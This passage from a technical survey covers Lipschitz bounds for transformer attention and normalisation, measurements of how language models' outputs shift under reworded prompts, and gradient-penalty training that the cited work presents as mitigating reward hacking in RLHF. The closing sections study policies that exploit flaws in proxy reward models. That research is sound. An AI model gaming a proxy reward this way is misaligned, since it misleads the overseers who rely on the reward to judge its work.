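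3. A larger R also puts the two values further apart, so each unit of weight that moves changes the output more. The two effects multiply, and the slope of the output at t = 0 is 2R²/3 + 1/3.

The slope is 1 at R = 1, 67 at R = 10 and 6,667 at R = 100. Since R can be arbitrarily large, no constant bounds the slope for every input.

Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz bound because each score is a product of two unrestricted inputs. The softmax function is not the cause, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its output changes by at most half as much as the scores do.

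Kim and colleagues propose an alternative called L2 attention, which scores two tokens by the negative squared distance between their vectors. With one further restriction on the weights, L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of tokens N, and the constant grows no faster than √N log N. But language models generally use dot-product attention, which this result does not cover.

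### Bounds for inputs of limited size

Dot-product attention does have a Lipschitz constant if no vector is longer than some radius R. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, proved this for bounded inputs, and Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how the constant depends on the length of the text. For attention in which each token sees only itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models, they prove that

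constant ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n).

Here n is the number of tokens, A is the matrix used to compare tokens, V is the matrix applied to the vectors before averaging, and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. The bound grows roughly in proportion to R²√n. Castin and colleagues found an average vector length of about 21.5 in one version of the language model BERT. If R is 21.5 and ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ are both 1, the bound is about 8,000 for 100 tokens and 80,000 for 10,000 tokens. In a 12-layer transformer, a tenfold increase in every layer raises the product bound by a factor of about 10¹².

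For attention that is not restricted to earlier tokens, Castin and colleagues construct inputs at which the Lipschitz constant grows as √n over every practical text length, so the growth is not just an artifact of a loose proof. All the vectors in these inputs are identical except one.

Castin and colleagues measured the local constant of attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 on real text, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the constant grew roughly like n^(1/4), so it doubled when the text was 16 times as long. On the constructed inputs it grew like √n, so the same increase in length would quadruple it. In the trained GPT-2, the constant sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had longer vectors. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds R fixed.

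A sharper bound uses the attention weights. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the two largest weights are p₁ and p₂, the slope of the softmax function is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This bound is 0.5 when two tokens share all the weight equally, 0.02 when the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.01 when 100 tokens share the weight equally. In a large vision transformer, the formula overestimated the exact slope by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for an earlier formula.

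Attention is therefore most sensitive when it is nearly tied between two tokens. Near-ties occur in real models, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* reports ratios of 0.4995 and 0.4999 on attention scores from Qwen3 and GPT-2, close to the maximum of 1/2. Yudin and colleagues' bound is local because it depends on the attention weights, which vary with the text. A guarantee for every text would still have to allow for a tie.

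### What normalisation layers do

Normalisation layers provide the necessary limit on R, the radius of the input to attention. RMSNorm, a common type, rescales each token's vector to a fixed length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. If the vector has 768 coordinates and the factors are all 1, its length after RMSNorm is √768, or about 27.7. Castin and colleagues point out that R then depends only on the network's parameters, whatever the text is.

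However, normalisation is steep near zero. Take two vectors that are zero except in one coordinate, where one has 0.001 and the other has −0.001. They are 0.002 apart before normalisation and 55 apart afterwards, a ratio of about 28,000. The ratio grows without limit as the vectors get shorter, so exact normalisation has no Lipschitz constant. In practice, developers add a small number ε to the mean square before taking its root. If the learned factors are 1, this caps the slope at 1/√ε, which is 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. *ROAD* (2026) relies on such a cap to bound part of a transformer for images.

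A 12-layer transformer with a normalisation layer before each of its 24 blocks would then have a product bound of about 10⁷², even if every block had a constant of 1. The actual slope of normalisation is usually much smaller than the bound assumes. For example, it is about 0.1 when a vector's coordinates have a typical size of 10. The product bound is so large because it allows the vectors to be close to zero at every layer, and a tighter bound would need a proof that they are not.

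*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives an infinite Lipschitz constant for a block that normalises after attention, and a finite one for attention that follows normalisation. The infinite constant applies to a block that may receive any input. Inside a network, the preceding block has already normalised the input, so the position of the normalisation layer matters less than the difference between the two constants suggests.

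### Training with a certified bound

Another approach is to build a transformer from parts with known Lipschitz constants and restrict its weights throughout training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) removes the normalisation layers, divides attention scores by the vectors' dimension rather than its square root, and rescales the activation function so that its steepest slope is 1.

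A transformer's residual connections can take a weighted average of the input and the block's output instead of their sum. In a 12-layer model, each connection gives a weight of 23/24 to the input and 1/24 to the block's output. If every block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the network, whatever its depth. If every block in the 12-layer model has a constant of 2, the network's constant is at most 2.7. With ordinary residual connections, the upper bound would be 3²⁴, or about 280 billion.

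After every training step, Newhouse and colleagues limited the largest singular value of each weight matrix. One method, "spectral normalisation", scales down the whole matrix. Another, "spectral soft cap", applies a polynomial that shrinks large singular values and hardly changes small ones. At one strength setting, it shrinks a singular value of 1 by 2.7% and a value of 0.1 by 0.0003%. With Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum size, the soft cap can be made just strong enough to cancel the largest possible one-step growth in the matrix's largest singular value.

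The largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict internet text. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens predicted correctly on held-out text. The last column gives the largest activation in the network on a batch of text.

| Model | Training tokens | Certified bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.7 billion | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
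| Singular values up to 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Singular values up to 8, soft cap | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Singular values up to 16 | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

Training a transformer with a Lipschitz bound of 10 reduced its accuracy by nearly half. Matching an ordinary transformer's accuracy took four times as much training text, and the resulting bound was too large to be useful as a guarantee.

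Most of the 264 orders of magnitude come from attention. With singular values up to 16, a feed-forward block can have a Lipschitz constant of 256, which after averaging multiplies the network's bound by 11.6. Twelve such blocks contribute only about 13 orders of magnitude. The bound for attention multiplies the maximum lengths of two vectors, and without normalisation those lengths can grow from layer to layer.

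Newhouse and colleagues had more success with a small model of three layers and two million parameters. It predicted Shakespeare's text character by character with 60% accuracy and had a certified Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, though they caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. A useful certificate therefore seems possible for a shallow network on an easy task.

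Later work has applied weight limits to much larger models. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) restricts the singular values of weights and updates in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and an eight-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. It reports better results than the AdamW and Muon optimisers, and activations that stay bounded. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that Muon with ordinary weight decay already limits each matrix, which makes the product bound easy to compute. With either method, the product can still grow with depth when the limits are above 1.

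*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) introduces an architecture that avoids this growth. For any fixed context, however long, its Lipschitz constant with respect to one chosen token is at most 1. This guarantee would not be enough for a reward model, because an edit elsewhere in the answer changes the context, and the paper proves only that the constant for such changes is finite.

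### Proved bounds and observed sensitivity

A network can have a huge upper bound on its Lipschitz constant and still be insensitive to changes in its input. The model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ had much smaller activations than the ordinary transformer. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case, but the size of the activations does not measure how much they change when the input does.

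Newhouse and colleagues tested sensitivity more directly on two small three-layer image classifiers, both about 45% accurate. One had a certified bound of 15 and the other a bound of 7,619. Fooling the network with the lower bound took larger changes to the images, so the bounds matched the order of the networks' sensitivity. But one pair of such networks is little evidence about language models.

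In *Fitting Is Not Enough*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how steeply LLaMA-2-7B's prediction loss changes with each token's embedding. The slope was below 0.02 for nearly all tokens and much higher for a few. The model has 64 residual connections, so even a factor of 2 for each would give a product bound above 10¹⁹. The true Lipschitz constant could lie anywhere between the largest sampled slope and that bound.

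Xu and colleagues use the average slope as a practical measure of smoothness because it follows a similar trend to the largest slope. A Lipschitz bound, however, depends on the few steep tokens. Xu and colleagues also found that compressing the weights to three bits noticeably increased the slopes but hardly affected the accuracy of the compressed computation. A compressed reward model could therefore become less smooth without an obvious loss of accuracy.

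### From token vectors to texts

An upper bound on how much a network's output changes with its input embeddings also applies to edits of the text. An edit such as replacing "5" with "50" moves the input from one embedding to another in a single jump, rather than by the tiny amounts that slopes describe. If the network has Lipschitz constant K and the two embeddings are a distance δ apart, the output changes by at most Kδ.

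The slope of the score measured at a real text gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the effect of changing a token. The score could be flat around the embeddings of both "5" and "50" and still differ greatly between them. It could also be very steep at "5" and have the same value at "50".

A further difficulty is that inserting a word shifts every later token by one position, so one edit can change the vectors at hundreds of positions. Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between two inputs by the largest difference at any single position, so changing one token can count as much as changing all of them.

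The vocabulary is finite, so the embeddings are bounded, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) concludes that assuming bounded inputs is not a serious limitation in practice. The Lipschitz constant is finite on such inputs, but we can't use it to rule anything out without knowing how large it is.

### From scores to probabilities

A reward model's final linear layer turns a vector into one number, so the model's Lipschitz constant is at most that of the map from the input to this vector, times the Euclidean norm of the layer's weight vector. The transport bound needs the Lipschitz constant of the reward error, and even a tight bound for the reward model would provide only part of that.

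A policy produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If no score changes by more than s, the next-token distribution changes by at most s/2 in total variation, and the log-probability of any token changes by at most 2s. These limits add up over the tokens in a response. With s = 0.01 and 200 tokens, the limit on total variation reaches 1, which is no limit at all because total variation never exceeds 1, and the probability of a particular response can change by a factor of up to e⁴, or about 55.

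The certificates from Newhouse and colleagues limit the root-mean-square change in scores over the vocabulary, not the change in each score, so a single score can still change a lot. With 50,000 tokens, a root-mean-square change of 0.01 allows one token's score to change by 2.2, enough to multiply its odds by about nine.

A certified upper bound on a policy's sensitivity would not establish Zhu and colleagues' condition either, because that condition fails when the proxy policy changes too little between prompts.

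## How smoothly language models respond to changes of prompt

Because no proof gives a usable bound on how much a full-sized transformer's responses change when a user rewords the prompt, researchers reword prompts and compare the results. Most do this to check whether they can trust benchmark scores, so they measure accuracy, which is quite different from the quantity in the theorems.

### Formatting and accuracy

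Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the wording of prompts and changed only the layout, such as separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering. They drew ten plausible formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They tested LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5.

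The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst prompt format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. In a wider search over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56. The gaps persisted with larger models, instruction tuning and more worked examples in the prompt. Changing the format could also reverse which of two models scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under another format 14% of the time.

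Rewording a prompt also has large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with the worst prompt and 45 points higher with the best.

Some of this variation comes from the scoring. Benchmarks often take the answer option the model rates most probable, or search the reply for a fixed pattern, and both methods can mark a correct answer wrong if it comes in an unexpected form. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates under probability scoring, but 0.5 points when another language model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer. Sclar and colleagues' main results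 also rank options by probability, so an unknown share of the gaps they report may come from the scoring too.

A model's accuracy can stay steady across prompts even when its answers to individual questions change. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's replies to 50 ARC-Challenge questions under all 12 templates. For 14% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, the figure was 48%.

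### Accuracy, answers and distributions

Accuracy, the chosen answer and the response distribution can each change while the others hardly change. If rewording a prompt corrects ten answers and makes ten correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same. The table compares the chosen answers with the response distributions for a yes-or-no question under two wordings.

| Probability of "yes" under each wording | Most likely answer | Total variation | KL divergence (nats) | Largest log-ratio |
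|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | Changes | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.04 |
| 95% and 85% | Stays the same | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.10 |
| 99.9% and 99.99% | Stays the same | 0.0009 | 0.0014 | 2.30 |

Zhu and colleagues' conditions use λ times the last column, which is largest where the most likely answer is most secure. Neither accuracy nor the number of changed answers bounds it.

This distance also counts some changes that Hua and colleagues rightly ignore. If a new template leads a model to reply "2" instead of "B" for the same option, the answer means the same thing. But the probability of the exact text "B" falls sharply, and the log-ratio distance includes the whole drop.

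Even studies of distributions tend to use weaker measures than the log-ratio distance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. It never exceeds log 2 and can be low even when the log-ratio distance is large. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare prompts with and without information about the user's identity, because KL can become arbitrarily large when a token is likely under one prompt and nearly impossible under the other. In the high-divergence cases the researchers inspected, 20 tokens out of vocabularies of at least 33,000 accounted for over 90% of the divergence.

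### How often paraphrases change answers

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) paraphrased one sentence in each of 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 14.1% of them differently. When they swapped the patient's gender instead, it answered 14.9% differently, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the first. Without the paraphrases for comparison, a researcher might have attributed all of the changed answers to gender.

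Larger edits changed more answers, but not in proportion to their size. When Llama-3.1-8B judged whether patients could manage at home, paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed its decision in 6% of cases, and paraphrasing 60% changed it in 14%. The smallest edits therefore had the largest effect per token changed, and small edits determine a local Lipschitz constant.

Some of the 6% may be sampling noise, however. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time, two of its answers to the same prompt will differ 18% of the time. Yang and colleagues measured this noise by drawing ten answers to each unchanged prompt. In 14 of 24 comparisons involving changes of gender or style, the effect exceeded the sampling noise, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase of the same length. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have altered the meaning of some medical details, which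 would make the paraphrase baseline too high.

They also asked Qwen3-32B whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with a paraphrase. The log-odds were usually too far from zero for a shift of 0.5 to change the answer. A shift of that size puts the two distributions at least 0.25λ apart in the log-ratio distance.

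### From single tokens to whole responses

These experiments measure one-word answers, while the theorems concern whole responses. A shift of 0.02 nats per token is hardly noticeable for one token, but over 500 tokens it adds up to 10 nats, which is a distance of 1.0 at λ = 0.1.

For a typical response, shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. If each token's log-probability moved up or down by 0.02 nats at random, the total over 500 tokens would usually be around 0.45 nats. But the log-ratio distance uses the response with the largest total. If at every step some token is at least 0.02 nats more likely under the first prompt than under the second, a 500-token response made of such tokens reaches at least 10 nats.

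*POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) introduces an index that is the closest published measurement to this distance. A model answers several versions of a prompt, and each answer's probability under the version that produced it is compared with its probability under the other versions. The index is the average absolute log-ratio of these probabilities, divided by the number of tokens in the answer. The table gives the results for open-ended instructions, with about 20 variants of each. Paraphrases change the wording of the request, and templates change the layout around it.

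| Model | Paraphrases: base model | Paraphrases: chat model | Templates: base model | Templates: chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.252 | 0.660 | 0.202 | 0.164 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.249 | 0.413 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.242 | 0.296 | 0.217 | 0.124 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.281 | 0.633 | 0.369 | 0.192 |

The answers were 30 tokens long, so 0.413 nats per token for the Llama-3 chat model is about 12.4 nats per answer. A typical paraphrase therefore changes the probability of a given answer by a factor of about 240,000. At λ = 0.1, the average distance between the two distributions is at least 1.24. The distance could be much larger, because it is the maximum over all possible answers, while the index is an average over answers the model gave.

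Multiplying the same rate by 500 tokens would probably overstate the shift for a typical long answer, because later tokens depend more on what the model has already written and less on how the user phrased the request.

### Scale, preference training and reasoning

Chat models have been through both instruction tuning and preference training. In the table, every chat model is more sensitive to paraphrases than its base model, and none is more sensitive to templates. Chatterjee and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the base models on instructions alone. The resulting models had paraphrase scores of 0.267 for Llama-2-7B and 0.278 for Mistral-7B, not far above the base models, so this kind of instruction tuning evidently does not explain the Llama-2 chat model's 0.660. Preference training is a likely cause, but the chat model also learned from different instructions, so the comparison can't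 confirm it.

A plausible mechanism is that a small λ amplifies any dependence of the reward on wording. The theorems' distance multiplies by λ, which removes this amplification. A preference-trained policy can therefore look much rougher by Chatterjee and colleagues' index than by Zhu and colleagues' distance.

The evidence on scale is mixed. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo was more sensitive than the one-billion version on multiple-choice questions and about equally sensitive on open-ended ones. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, larger vision-language models tended to be less stable than smaller ones from the same family, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a benchmark on which larger models resisted perturbations better. Adding one worked example to the prompt had a clearer effect than any of these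 differences in size, cutting Llama-2-7B's paraphrase score on multiple-choice questions from 0.16 to 0.035.

Reasoning before answering does not reliably make models less sensitive to wording. In *ROBORMBENCH*, it made GPT-5.1 more stable under paraphrase and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less stable. *ReasonIF* (2025) found no significant difference between two wordings in how well three reasoning models followed instructions about the form of their reasoning, and concluded that such models are largely insensitive to wording. Two wordings are weak evidence for that conclusion, and DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, changed one medical answer in seven.

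More recent models have shown stable averages on at least one task. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things they would attend to first, such as a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. It found no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living subject first across 262 paraphrased prompts. Because this is an average, opposite changes on different prompts could cancel out.

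For a reasoning model, the distance also depends on whether the response includes the reasoning or only the final answer. With the reasoning included, 5,000 tokens at 0.02 nats each add up to 100 nats. The distance for the final answer alone can be far smaller and is never larger, because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that lead to it, and a sum cannot change by a greater factor than its most affected term.

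Outside researchers cannot calculate these ratios for models whose token probabilities are hidden (Yang and colleagues name Claude as an example), but they can compare samples. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) describes a method that draws several responses to each of two prompts, measures how similar the responses are, and shuffles them between the prompts to test whether chance could explain the difference. The method produces an effect size and a p-value for open-ended text. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses the same approach and assumes that the embedding used to score similarity agrees with human judgement. The test would miss a reply that occurs once in a million samples, although such a reply can dominate the log-ratio distance.

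### Estimates of local Lipschitz constants

Turning any of these results into a Lipschitz ratio requires dividing by a distance between prompts. The index does not involve such a distance, so this example assumes that two paraphrases have embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95, which puts them about 0.32 apart. The Llama-3 chat model's average distance is at least 1.24 at λ = 0.1, so the ratio would be at least 3.9.

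Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, come closer to a measured constant. They treat the log-probability of the correct next token as a function of the hidden state at some layer. If two prompts give hidden states h₀ and h₁, then for small differences

|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖, approximately.

The gradient's length acts as a local Lipschitz constant for that token. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was lower in the later layers than in the early ones, but the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the product of the two rose. Liu and Chu conclude that language models move paraphrases apart, whereas an image classifier moves images of the same class closer together.

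That contrast is weaker than it looks. The image classifier's vectors were scaled to length 1 before distances were measured, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The figure of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, so part of the growth may be due only to the vectors getting longer. A first-order formula is also unreliable over a distance of 70.

Their other evidence is better. Among 11 models with up to four billion parameters, those with a larger average product than others in the same family were also more sensitive by an existing measure. Making the two hidden states identical at one layer reduced the sensitivity. In every model except two small GPT-2 models, the choice of template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did.

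Other estimates concern different maps:

- *Task Facet Learning* (2024) estimates a constant for each model and task from 30 paraphrases by GPT-4, with distances based on the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The output is accuracy on a validation set, so the constant says nothing direct about distributions.
- *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) starts from a shift in the next-token distribution, measured in total variation, and records the change in the log-likelihood of the continuation. A fitted line has a slope of 0.04, but the 95th percentile of the individual ratios is about 1.5, nearly forty times as steep.
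- *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) samples pairs of inputs while moving the model's parameters away from their starting values. Both the average ratio and the largest one rose gradually with the distance moved.
- *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* gives a constant for the last step only, from the final vector to the token scores. It equals the length of the longest output vector in the vocabulary and leaves open how far a rewording moves the final vector.

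*Entropy-informed Decoding* presents its figures as empirical support for a Lipschitz assumption. But the assumption requires a bound on the largest ratio, and the paper does not report how large the ratio was in the 5% of samples where it exceeded 1.5.

### Testing the condition between proxy and true policies

Zhu and colleagues' condition requires prompts with similar outputs under the proxy policy to have similar outputs under the true policy. A direct test could run as follows:

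1. Train two policies from the same reference policy with the same λ, one on plentiful cheap comparisons and one on expert comparisons.
2. Choose pairs of prompts and, for each pair, a fixed list of possible answers. Compute each policy's probabilities for the answers on the list and rescale them to sum to one.
3. For each pair, compute the log-ratio distance between the two prompts under each policy, and divide the expert policy's distance by the proxy policy's.
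4. Report the upper quantiles of this ratio, such as the 95th and 99th percentiles, along with the largest value.

The fixed list makes the distances exact. With open-ended text, a tester could search only a sample of responses for the largest log-ratio. This would underestimate both distances, so their ratio could be too high or too low. The list also excludes the gibberish strings that can make L look small. However, the result applies only to the listed answers.

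With exact distances, a single pair can refute a proposed constant. For example, a pair with a ratio of 8 disproves the claim that L is 5. No sample can prove the claim, though. If 3,000 independently chosen pairs all have ratios below 5, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all pairs exceed 5. A million prompts form about 500 billion pairs, so up to 500 million of them could still have ratios above 5.

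The prompt pairs most likely to break the limit are those that the proxy policy barely distinguishes, because the ratio's denominator is then near zero. The two-stage method also fails on these pairs. Random sampling would seldom find them, so a tester should search for prompts that the proxy policy treats most alike, and add pairs of similar cases that experts treat differently.

Small proxy distances are hard to measure, though. In the earlier example of the undecided student, a proxy distance of 0.02λ gave a ratio of about 230. If training noise can shift that distance by 0.02λ either way, the true ratio could be anything from about 115 to infinity. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how large the noise is. When the proxy distance is below the noise level, the ratio means little, and it is more informative to report how far the expert policy separates the prompts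 that the proxy policy cannot tell apart. Paraphrases would help to calibrate this distance, as they do for Yang and colleagues. If the expert policy separates the prompts no further than it separates paraphrases, there is no evidence that the proxy policy has missed a distinction.

The test needs a control, because the shared reference policy alone can pull the ratios towards 1. The tester should train another proxy policy on the cheap comparisons, with the preferred answers chosen at random. If this policy's ratios are just as low, the first policy's low ratios are no evidence that the cheap raters make the same distinctions as the experts.

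Neither the December 2024 version of Zhu and colleagues' paper nor their conference slides include such a test with human raters. A suitable data set would contain ratings from both cheap raters and experts for the same answers to the same prompts, with enough ratings per prompt to estimate how strongly each group prefers one answer over another.

MedPerturb, the collection of 100 clinical cases that Yang and colleagues reanalysed, provides part of what the test needs. Gourabathina and colleagues, who created it, compared language models with human experts on several versions of each case, and a researcher could add judgements from medical students. But the versions differ in gender and style, which should not affect the treatment, so they can only be used to check whether students and experts treat equivalent cases alike. The condition is most likely to fail on similar cases that need different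 treatment. Shen and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of similar questions with different answers, which would be closer to what the test needs if both experts and cheaper raters judged the answers.

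## Training methods that enforce smoothness

Developers can also try to train for smoothness directly, for example by enforcing Lipschitz constants in transformers or training reward models to score paraphrases alike. Both methods reduced accuracy on ordinary text. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and penalise the policy for reaching weights where small changes would sharply alter the average proxy reward. They argue that the reward model is more accurate where the average reward is flat.

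### A penalty on the gradient

Let θ be the policy's weights and J(θ) its average proxy reward. The length of the gradient ∇J(θ) is the steepest slope of J at θ. Training maximises

J(θ) − (c/2) ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where c sets the strength of the penalty. An exact update would need second derivatives of J, so the method estimates their effect with a finite difference:

1. Sample responses, score them and compute the gradient g₁.
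2. Shift the weights by h × g₁ in the direction that lowers the reward, where h is a small number, and compute the gradient g₂ there from the same responses.
3. Restore the original weights and update them in the direction g₁ + c(g₂ − g₁)/h.

In the mathematics experiments, c and h were both 0.001, so the update reduced to g₂, the gradient of a slightly worse policy. Computing the second gradient adds little time. In one set of runs, each update took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.06, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

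An appendix links the penalty to Lipschitz continuity, following an argument by Zhao and colleagues from 2022. By the mean value theorem, two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂ satisfy

|J(θ₁) − J(θ₂)| ≤ ‖∇J(ζ)‖ × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

for some point ζ between them. When the two are very close, ‖∇J(θ)‖ acts as a local Lipschitz constant for the map from parameters to training objective.

That constant describes a single point, and it is zero at the top of any smooth peak. If J = −500θ² for a single weight, the slope is 0 at the top and 100 in magnitude at a distance of 0.1. For a peak a thousand times flatter, the slope is still 0 at the top but only 0.1 at the same distance. The penalty therefore favours the flatter peak only while the weights are away from the top, although noisy updates usually keep them away from it.

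### From flat weights to accurate rewards

The theory treats responses as points in a continuous space, and the policy as an average response plus normally distributed noise of fixed size. Changing the weights moves the average response. If the proxy reward is flat in the weights and its slope changes gradually between responses, the policy should rarely produce two nearby responses with very different scores.

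Such pairs indicate errors if the true reward is L-Lipschitz in the response. If two responses lie within a distance δ but their proxy scores differ by more than K, and K exceeds Lδ, the proxy is wrong about the gap. Ackermann and colleagues prove that

excess Bradley-Terry loss ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P,

where P is the probability that two responses from the policy form such a pair, and the excess is relative to the loss of the true reward. With L = 1, δ = 0.1, K = 1 and P = 1%, the excess is at least 0.00085.

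In these results, flatness puts an upper limit on P, and P puts a lower limit on the loss. A flatter maximum therefore lowers the minimum possible loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the actual loss is low.

The step from weights to responses also has a gap. The paper derives an upper bound on the radius of the flat region around the average response, using the direction in which the weights move that average most, but a guarantee needs a lower bound, which uses the direction in which they move it least.

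For text, flatness in the weights can be unrelated to smoothness in the responses. In a softmax policy with one adjustable weight per response, the gradient of the expected proxy reward with respect to the weight for response y is π(y) × (r̃(y) − average r̃), which doesn't depend on the distances between responses. If the three dosage answers are equally likely and the proxy scores them 0.90, 0.10 and 0.85, the gradient has length 0.21. Swapping the scores of answers B and C leaves that length unchanged but reduces the proxy's Lipschitz constant from 0.8 to 0.16 per character edit.

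Real networks share weights between responses, so an update that favours one answer tends to favour similar answers too. This sharing might connect the two kinds of smoothness, but the theory doesn't establish how strongly. The connection to prompts is even weaker because J averages over them. Opposite gradients for two prompts cancel, so the total gradient can be small even when the model behaves very differently on each.

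Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes continuous responses. They also acknowledge that a suitable distance between texts is hard to define, and suggest using the policy's hidden states to measure it. They warn that the penalty could favour flat but incorrect regions, and the length bonus discussed earlier fits that description.

### Resetting the reference policy

The first experiments regularise the gradient indirectly, by replacing the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy about every 200 steps. The gradient spikes after each reset and then shrinks as the reward levels off, so repeated long cycles should lead to flatter regions.

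The task was to summarise Reddit posts, with an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the gold reward model. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model scored above the reference summaries.

| Policy | Before preference training | DPO | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with KL penalty and resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
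| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets helped in three of the four cases. In theory they should be equivalent to a weaker penalty, because each cycle multiplies the policy's probabilities by another factor of exp(r̃/λ). After k cycles, the closed-form policy is therefore the same as with a coefficient of λ/k. Ackermann and colleagues compared λ = 0.3 with resets to λ = 0.06 without them. After the equivalent number of cycles, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Lowering λ step by step, without changing the reference policy, recovered only part of the difference.

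Two training procedures with the same theoretical optimum and similar proxy reward ended with different gold reward. This is striking given the theorems about closed-form policies, but it doesn't establish that flatness caused the difference.

### Results with the explicit penalty

The next experiments used Qwen2.5 policies and replaced the KL penalty with the gradient penalty. The percentages are win rates against reference answers for AlpacaFarm (everyday instructions), and accuracies for GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MATH (competition mathematics problems).

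| Task and reward | Policy size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
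| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| MATH, fixed rules | 1.5B | 46.3 | 54.8 | Not reported | 57.6 |

The gradient penalty did best in every row. On AlpacaFarm, the researchers tuned both penalties. GPT-4.1-nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the final results, so learning that model's biases would count as success. The researchers repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5B model three times. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, but results with the same method varied by more than ten points between repetitions. Resets beat the gradient penalty, 42.4% to 40.2%, in the repetition with the most accurate reward model.

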